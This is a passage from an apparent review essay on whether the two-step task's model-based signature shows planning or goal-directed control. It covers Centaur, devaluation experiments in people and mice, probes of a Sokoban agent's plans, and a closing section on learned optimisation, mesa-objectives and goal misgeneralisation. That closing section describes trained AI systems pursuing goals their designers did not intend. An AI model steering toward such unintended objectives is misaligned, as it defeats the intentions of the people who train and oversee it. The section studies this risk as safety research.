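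The earlier choices in a two-step game contain information about its transitions and rewards. In the carpet version, the lamps on the two mountains have different letters, so the choice of lamp reveals where the carpet landed. The choices don't directly show whether the player received a coin, but a player who picks the same lamp on her next visit is more likely to have received one there than a player who changes lamps. A model could therefore recover part of the signature without seeing any outcomes. Removing the instructions might not matter much either, because a complete record soon shows where each carpet usually flies.

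For these reasons, good predictions from a shortened prompt don't prove that a model doesn't use the missing information when it is available. An experimenter could test this more directly by keeping the prompt complete and changing one fact. Suppose the last trip included a rare transition and earned a coin. If the experimenter changes the coin to no coin and the prediction stays the same, the model did not use that outcome. If the prediction shifts towards repeating the first choice, as a planner's should, the model combined the outcome with something else in the record, though it may have done so by a fixed rule rather than by planning.

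### From imitation to mechanism

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* criticises the further inference that Centaur works like a human mind because it matches human behaviour, and calls this inference the ascription fallacy. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so the match is unsurprising, and many different mechanisms could produce it. The paper applies the same objection to the brain recordings, since two systems exposed to the same sequence of events can have similar representations without choosing in the same way.

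The paper supports this argument with an experiment on the two-step task. Other language models, without being fine-tuned on the task, received information about its structure through retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. These models matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. The paper also reports that models without task-specific fine-tuning can align closely with brain recordings.

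These results are good evidence against treating Centaur's fit as a special sign of human-like cognition, since models can reach a similar fit without Centaur's training. They are weaker evidence about what happens inside Centaur. The comparison models are also language models, so they might use the same mechanism as Centaur. A difference that isn't statistically significant also doesn't show that two models fit equally well.

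*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* assesses Centaur on the Minimal Cognitive Grid as well as on its fit to behaviour. The grid covers how far a system's internal structure corresponds to that of the natural system it models, how general the system is, and how closely its performance matches the natural system's. For the two-step task, the paper requires the three components described earlier, which are learning from feedback, evaluation through the transitions, and memory. It concludes that Centaur reproduces human input and output without implementing plausible cognitive mechanisms.

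That conclusion goes further than the behavioural evidence. All three components are abilities a system must have, and a network can learn to carry them out in its activity without a designer building a separate part for each. The meta-trained recurrent networks learn from feedback in this way while their weights stay fixed. Centaur's transcript supplies at least part of the memory. It is harder to establish whether Centaur uses the task's transitions to evaluate actions, and neither its architecture nor its fit to human choices can settle this.

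In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Pirolli and his co-authors make a related objection to Centaur as a theory. They argue that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and they note that its creators, when they published the work, toned down their early claim to have the first unified model of human cognition. The published article describes translating Centaur into a unified theory as the next step for research, and its supplement acknowledges a clear gap between Centaur's architecture and the human brain.

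Elsewhere, the Centaur paper makes stronger claims about how the model works. Its supplement calls Centaur a rational and adaptive system because earlier research found that in-context learning implicitly implements Bayesian inference. That research studied other systems, and even if Centaur does perform Bayesian inference, it may not look ahead in the two-step task.

Binz and colleagues answer two simpler objections in the published article. They tested versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for instructions, reasoning and other purposes, and none predicted human choices better than the original Llama, so fine-tuning on just any text is not enough. They also looked for signs that Llama had memorised the experiments' instructions and found none. Llama could still have learned about the two-step task from papers that describe it in other words, which a check for memorised text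 would not rule out.

### Looking for strategies inside language models

Another approach is to look for organised functions inside language models. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) extracted features with sparse autoencoders, the method used to find prediction errors in Llama. They grouped features that responded to similar tasks into "parcels", named after the regions in brain maps. In Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, 270 parcels gave the best balance between detail and overlap.

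The texts that most strongly activated the same parcel were more similar in meaning than texts that activated different parcels (average similarities of 0.64 and 0.43). Changing a parcel's activity shifted the model's output in the direction expected from the parcel's assigned function. Two other models had partly matching parcels. These results are evidence that the parcels correspond to something the models use.

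Sun and colleagues looked for signs of strategies in the internal activity of language models that simulated behaviour in the two-step task, and used them to revise the standard mixture of model-based and model-free learning. If the revised mixture fits human choices better, that is evidence about people, even though the idea came from a language model. The work also suggests that the language models' simulated choices are associated with internal patterns that researchers can interpret as strategies. To show that a model uses such a strategy, researchers would need to change the relevant parts of its internal activity during the task and check whether its first-stage choices change as the strategy predicts.

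### The imitator's own control

A model trained to imitate human choices may have to carry out a planning calculation to predict people who plan. Suppose the two ships swap their usual destinations halfway through a game, and the training data included nothing like this. A person who plans will soon choose the other ship. To predict her choices from the moment of the swap, the model has to use where each ship now leads and which planet has been giving rewards. Accurate predictions in such a game would be much better evidence of planning than a good score on a game that changes only the story.

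Even then, Centaur would be using this calculation to predict someone else's choice. A chess commentator can work out a player's best move without wanting that player to win. A program can turn Centaur's prediction into an action by entering the predicted key into the game, but fine-tuning favoured that prediction because people tended to press that key. If the key often leads to treasure, that may simply be because the people in the data were looking for treasure.

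The difference between imitating people and seeking reward is clearest on tasks that people do badly. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a study in which participants had to predict the responses of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. Centaur predicted people's responses correctly 64% of the time but the artificial agent's only 35% of the time, and the original participants had shown the same pattern. An accuracy of 35% would be a poor result for a system meant to score points, but a system that imitates the participants should have the same difficulty they did.

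The two-step task allows a similar test. Some people keep choosing the same ship after a lucky rare transition, even when the record shows that the other ship usually flies to the richer planet. A model should repeat this mistake if it has learned to imitate these people, but switch ships if it has learned to collect treasure.

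## What would show goal-directed control

Researchers often go straight from the model-based signature to goal-directed control. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe the interaction of reward and transition as reflecting "a more goal-directed strategy". This inference combines three claims, and an agent can satisfy one without satisfying the next:

1. The agent uses knowledge of where its actions lead. To establish this, an experimenter has to change the transitions and see whether the choices change too, because a fixed rule can produce the signature while the transitions stay the same.
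2. The agent evaluates outcomes when it chooses. This requires evidence that it predicts a state or an outcome before acting, and that the choice depends on this prediction and on the outcome's current value.
3. A goal controls the choice. If the outcome loses its worth, the agent has to change its choice before it can learn from a disappointing result.

Outcome devaluation tests the last claim most directly. If people with a strong model-based signature also respond strongly to devaluation, the signature might substitute for the older test.

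### Do the two measures agree in people?

In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, 18 healthy men did a devaluation task and the two-step task. In the first, they learned which symbols brought chocolate milk and which brought tomato juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they no longer wanted any, and chose between the symbols again without receiving either drink. Among the 13 men left after exclusions, those who shifted their choices more away from the symbol for the devalued drink also had a stronger interaction of reward and transition in the two-step task (rank correlation 0.71) and a higher mixing weight (rank correlation 0.50).

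Estimates from 13 people are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the larger correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The researchers used one-tailed tests because they had predicted a positive relationship, and the correlation with the mixing weight would not be significant in a two-tailed test (p ≈ 0.08).

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, devalued the outcomes of the two-step task itself. In their first experiment, 90 people recruited online played two alternating games, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents, and each choice cost 1 cent. After 200 trials, the players saw a message that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more of those coins would earn them nothing. They then had ten more chances to choose in each game, without seeing the results. A player trying to earn money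 should have stopped paying for the worthless coins.

Players who responded more selectively after the devaluation had shown a stronger model-based signature beforehand. The interaction coefficient was 0.08 for a player of average devaluation sensitivity and rose by 0.10 with each standard deviation of sensitivity, so it was close to zero for a player one standard deviation below the average. The relationship is modest, since the reported t value of 2.95 implies that the signature explained only about 9% of the variation in devaluation sensitivity.

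Players who kept choosing in the devalued game generally knew that its coins were worthless. When all players could collect coins freely from a display, they took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. But players could also see from the colour of the screen's border which coin each game offered, so they could stop playing for the worthless coin without using anything they had learned about the options.

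The second experiment closed this loophole. Ninety-five new participants played a single game, in which one second-stage state gave gold coins and the other gave silver. After 150 ordinary trials, there were 50 in which one state paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%. By then, participants chose the option that usually led to the better state on 72% of trials. Gillan and colleagues then devalued the coin from the better state and recorded ten choices without feedback. To avoid the worthless coin, participants had to know which first-stage option usually led to it. The interaction coefficient was 0.24 at average devaluation sensitivity and rose by 0.15 with each standard deviation increase in sensitivity. Differences in understanding the instructions or in the free collection of coins did not explain the relationship.

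*Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues, 2016) found a weaker connection using a different devaluation test. Participants learned which key opened each of six boxes, each with one animal pictured on the outside and another hidden inside. The experimenters then declared two of the six hidden animals worthless. Participants had one second to open a box if its hidden animal was still valuable, or leave it closed if not. After three of the 28 participants were excluded, selective responding had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the strength of model-based choice. A linear fit explained only 5.5% of the variation, and the correlation between selective responding and the mixing weight was not significant.

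Two details weaken this result further. People with stronger model-based choice opened more of the valuable boxes, but they did not leave significantly more of the worthless ones closed. Leaving worthless boxes closed is the part of the test that most clearly separates goal-directed action from habit, so the correlation may partly reflect general performance. Visual short-term memory was also related to selective responding. Sjoerds and colleagues suggest that it partly explains the connection between the tasks, but their test of this was inconclusive.

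All three groups of researchers also looked for a relationship between devaluation sensitivity and model-free learning, and none found one. A person who keeps working for a worthless outcome may therefore be a weak planner rather than an especially strong model-free learner. The short training in these experiments could also explain this result. *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control in experimental and real-life settings* suggests that the animal-box test is more sensitive to the strength of goal-directed control than to that of habits, because people don't practise long enough to form strong habits.

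This agreement in people doesn't justify using the signature as a substitute for devaluation in artificial agents. People differ in memory and understanding, which can affect both measures, and most come to the experiment already wanting money. A network trained only on the two-step task doesn't share this background. With a latent-state strategy, it could show a perfect signature by inferring which state is richer and following a fixed rule, without representing the outcome separately from its reward signal.

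### When the transitions reverse

Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, designed a version of the task for mice in which fixed rules don't work. A mouse first pokes its nose into a top or bottom port. Either the left or the right port then lights up, and a poke there may bring a drop of water. In some blocks of trials, the top port leads to the left port 80% of the time, and the bottom port leads to the right port also 80% of the time. In other blocks, these probabilities are reversed. The chance of water also changes between blocks, and is either 80% on one side and 20% on the other, or 40% on both. The mouse gets no signal when a block ends, so it has to discover the change from experience.

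Under these conditions, the location of a reward no longer predicts which first choice is better. Suppose a mouse has learned to choose the top port after a reward on the left and the bottom port after a reward on the right, and to do the opposite after no reward. When the top port usually leads left, this rule picks the better option on about 80% of trials in blocks with unequal rewards. After the transitions reverse, it picks the better option on only 20%, so it does no better than chance overall if the two arrangements last equally long. An agent with a fixed latent-state rule would do worse after a reversal, because it infers more accurately which side is rewarded more often and would therefore choose the wrong port more consistently.

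The analysis covered 230,237 trials from 17 mice, all from day 22 of training onwards. By the end of blocks with unequal rewards, the mice chose the better port 68% of the time. They adapted faster when the transitions reversed (time constant 17.6 trials) than when the rewards did (22.7 trials). A simple model-free learner would adapt to both changes at about the same speed, because in both cases it would detect only that its preferred port now led to reward less often.

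The mice's stay probabilities lacked the usual model-based signature. The mice were more likely to repeat a choice after a reward and after a common transition, but the interaction between the two was not significant (p = 0.79). Akam and colleagues had found in earlier simulations that a planner can produce a similar pattern if it has to learn the transitions. Such a planner chooses the port it expects to lead to the better side. A common transition supports that expectation, while a rare one suggests that the transitions may have reversed. The mice's choices did show an interaction two or more trials later, but matched neither a pure planner nor a pure model-free learner.

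Akam and colleagues' best-fitting model combined planning and model-free learning with forgetting, a tendency to repeat choices over several trials, and preferences for particular movements. They also found that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal brain region, predicted which state a choice would lead to. Interfering with this region disrupted model-based updating but not the basic tendency to repeat rewarded choices. These results provide more direct evidence of evaluation at the time of choice than stay probabilities can.

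### What the reversing task would show in a network

A meta-trained network could learn the reversing task without learning to look ahead. Each mouse went through roughly 210 blocks in the analysed sessions, whereas the two-step networks of 2018 experienced about 25,000 reward swaps during training. With that much practice, a network could learn to infer both which state is richer and which way the transitions currently run, and then select its action from a small table:

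| | A usually leads to a | A usually leads to b |
|---|---|---|
| State a is richer | Choose A | Choose B |
| State b is richer | Choose B | Choose A |

Choices alone may not distinguish this network from a planner. Let p be its probability that a is richer and q its probability that A usually leads to a, and suppose the two conditions change independently. With fixed 80% transitions and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a planner that inferred the richer state preferred A by 0.36 × (2p − 1). Uncertainty about the transitions adds one more factor:

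value of A − value of B = 0.36 × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

An agent that uses the table can calculate the chance that A is the correct choice minus the chance that B is, which equals (2p − 1) × (2q − 1). If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, this difference is −0.48, so both agents favour B. As with fixed transitions, the two agents' preferences differ only by a constant factor, which a suitable inverse temperature cancels out.

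Success on the reversing task would still be stronger evidence than the standard signature, because it would show that the network keeps track of where its actions lead and uses that information. Moskovitz and colleagues' agent received a cue when the transitions reversed, whereas this network would have to infer the reversal from its own experience. But success would not show that the network predicts the next state before choosing.

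A larger task would make a memorised table less plausible. If each of five first-stage actions leads mainly to a different one of five states, the transitions can be arranged in 120 ways. Any of the five states can be the most rewarding, so there are 600 combinations. An experimenter could train the network on some of these combinations and test it on the rest. A network that had learned a separate response for each training combination would fail the test, while one that could combine its knowledge of transitions and rewards should succeed.

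### Changing what an outcome is worth

Gillan and colleagues' second experiment offers a model for testing goal-directed control in artificial agents. Suppose state a gives gold coins on 80% of visits and state b gives silver coins on 20%. Each coin is initially worth one point. Action A leads to state a 80% of the time and to state b otherwise, while action B leads to state b 80% of the time and to state a otherwise. A is therefore worth 0.68 points on average and B is worth 0.32, so the agent learns to choose A.

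The experimenter then makes gold worthless and records the agent's next first-stage choice before it receives any new reward. A is now worth only 0.04 points, from the occasional silver coin after a rare transition, while B is worth 0.16. The agent should switch to B. The prediction for each strategy depends on how the agent learns about the change:

| Strategy | Told that gold is worthless | Placed in a several times and given gold worth no points |
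|---|---|---|
| Model-free learning | Chooses A | Chooses A |
| Reward-as-cue | Follows the last trial (A after gold in a) | Chooses B |
| Latent-state | Chooses A | Chooses B |
| Planner with one stored value per state | Chooses A | Chooses B |
| Planner that knows which coin each state gives | Chooses B | Chooses B |

Placing the agent in state a exposes a model-free learner, because the stored value of A doesn't change when the agent reaches a without choosing A. But agents that use the shortcuts pass this test. If the agent registers only points, it can't distinguish a worthless gold coin from an ordinary unrewarded trial. A reward-as-cue or latent-state agent has already learned to favour B after such trials, so it can choose B without a model of what A leads to.

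Telling the agent about the change is a stricter test. The standard planner of the two-step task fails it because it stores only a single number for each second-stage state, not which coin the state gives. To switch immediately, an agent has to connect A with state a, state a with gold, and gold with its new worth. An agent can therefore plan in the two-step task and still fail this test. Sjoerds and colleagues similarly suggest that devaluation tests may mainly reflect sensitivity to an outcome's value, while the two-step task also reflects sensitivity to what actions lead to.

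A recurrent network would first have to learn what a message about a coin's worth means. The experimenter could teach it this in a separate game, where it chooses directly between gold and silver coins whose worth varies. In the two-step game, both coins would keep their worth throughout training. When a coin's worth first changed in that game, after training, the network would have to apply what it had learned about such messages in a new setting. If it had instead trained on the two-step game with many changes in worth, it could have learned another fixed rule, to choose B whenever gold was worthless.

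The instruction is easier to give to a language model, since the experimenter can add a sentence such as "The bank no longer accepts gold coins". The options and states should have neutral names, and the sentence should not mention either state, or the model might avoid a state just because it was named alongside bad news. As a control, the experimenter could make silver worthless instead, and the model should then keep choosing A. The experimenter can run both versions from the same record of past trials, which isn't possible with an animal.

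None of the experiments on networks and language models described above included this probe. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* (Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2016) presents a model of the animal brain that explains how the current value of a reward can control an action. In the simulation, the sight of a lever activates a representation of the food it brings, and the value of that food depends on the animal's internal state, such as being full of one food but not another. The model shows how a system could respond to devaluation, but it doesn't show that meta-RL or language-model training produces such a system.

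### Altering a plan inside a network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger evidence of planning in another network trained by model-free reinforcement learning, an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Looking ahead is useful because a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent's recurrent network performs three rounds of computation before each move and was trained on 250 million steps of play.

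Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They first looked for plans using linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from the network's activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that received only the current board, so the network's activity contained information about future moves that wasn't easy to read from the board itself.

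The decoded moves usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. It sometimes replaced a short but impossible route with a longer one that worked. Making the agent wait five steps before moving gave it extra computation, which made the decoded plans more accurate. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less conclusive than the evidence that it forms them, because it comes mainly from examples of replaced routes.

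To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. During play, they changed its activity so that the squares on the short route represented "never" and the start of the long route represented the appropriate direction. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in random directions:

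| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's planned path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random change, same levels | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Change the planned path of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random change, same levels | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes worked too, possibly because disrupting the short route is occasionally enough to send the agent the other way. Their success varied greatly between the five sets of random directions. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where changing the plan worked 80.6% of the time and random changes almost never did. The network's decoded plans also changed after the interventions, as they should if the agent was following a different plan and had not merely been disturbed.

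These experiments are far stronger evidence of evaluation at the time of choice than the two-step results are. They also show that a network can learn to plan without being given a planning procedure or trained to predict the next state. But Sokoban gives a much stronger incentive to plan than a two-step task with fixed transitions. The puzzles vary, so no short rule covers them all, and a bad move can be irreversible. The network's grid-like layers also match the layout of the puzzle. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in another game, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

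Even this agent hasn't passed a devaluation test, because the researchers changed its route to the targets but not the value of getting boxes there. An agent might plan skilfully towards the targets and keep doing so after reaching them no longer brought any reward. To test this, an experimenter could signal to the agent that one kind of target no longer counts and see whether it changes its plans before receiving any reward.

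### Learned goals: search or steering?

The difference between a planned choice and a learned rule also matters in AI safety, where researchers want to know whether training can give a system goals that its designers didn't intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for a way to do so, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a training algorithm can find a network that doesn't search but still earns reward.

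Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that does search a mesa-optimiser, and they call the objective it uses in that search its mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Both can also differ from the reward used in training. In their example, an agent learns to reach the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. It is then put in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red. If it has learned to seek doors, it goes to a blue door, but if it has learned to seek red things, it may navigate just as skilfully to a red object instead.

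Others think that reliable steering towards an outcome matters more than the mechanism behind it. On this view, a system that keeps reaching the same result from many starting points, and finds ways around obstacles, can be just as useful or dangerous if it relies on many learned rules as it would be if it used search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge part of this point. They assume that search makes coherent objectives likely, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

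The reason to examine a system's internal workings is that its behaviour in familiar situations can't establish what it will do in unfamiliar ones. When a familiar route closes, a planner may find a new one, while a rule that worked perfectly in training may fail. But internal evidence is hard to obtain, and finding a search process doesn't by itself show what the system is searching for. Behavioural tests can address these problems by changing the routes, the obstacles and the value of outcomes separately, although they can never cover every situation.

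If goal-directed control is defined by search, the standard two-step signature is almost no evidence for it. A planner that compares two actions by their expected reward does a very small search, and a latent-state agent can make the same choices by applying a rule, with all the search done during training. The reversing task doesn't distinguish the two either if the latent-state agent has learned the right action for every combination of conditions. Evidence for search would have to come from inside the network, as it did in Sokoban.

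For those who care mainly about steering, the signature is weak positive evidence. The agent keeps returning to the more rewarding state after the rewards change, despite occasional rare transitions. But these are a narrow range of disturbances, and the agent has met most of them many times in training. The evidence would be better if the agent also succeeded after the transitions changed in a way it had not met in training, and better still if it succeeded after an equally unfamiliar change in the value of an outcome.

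Both views must also account for the fact that the experimenter sets the reward. In a meta-trained network, reward shapes the weights during training, but once the weights are frozen, it is only another input. If the experimenter then swapped wins and zeros in this input, the network would head for the state where it won less often. This would show that the network steered towards the input it had been trained to pursue, but not that it valued winning separately from that input.

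With a prompted language model, the experimenter states the goal in the prompt. If the instructions change from collecting treasure to collecting junk, and the model immediately chooses the ship that usually leads to more junk, that would be good evidence of goal-directed control within the game, because the model is using information about outcomes to follow the new instructions. It would not show whether the model has any goal that persists when the instructions change.
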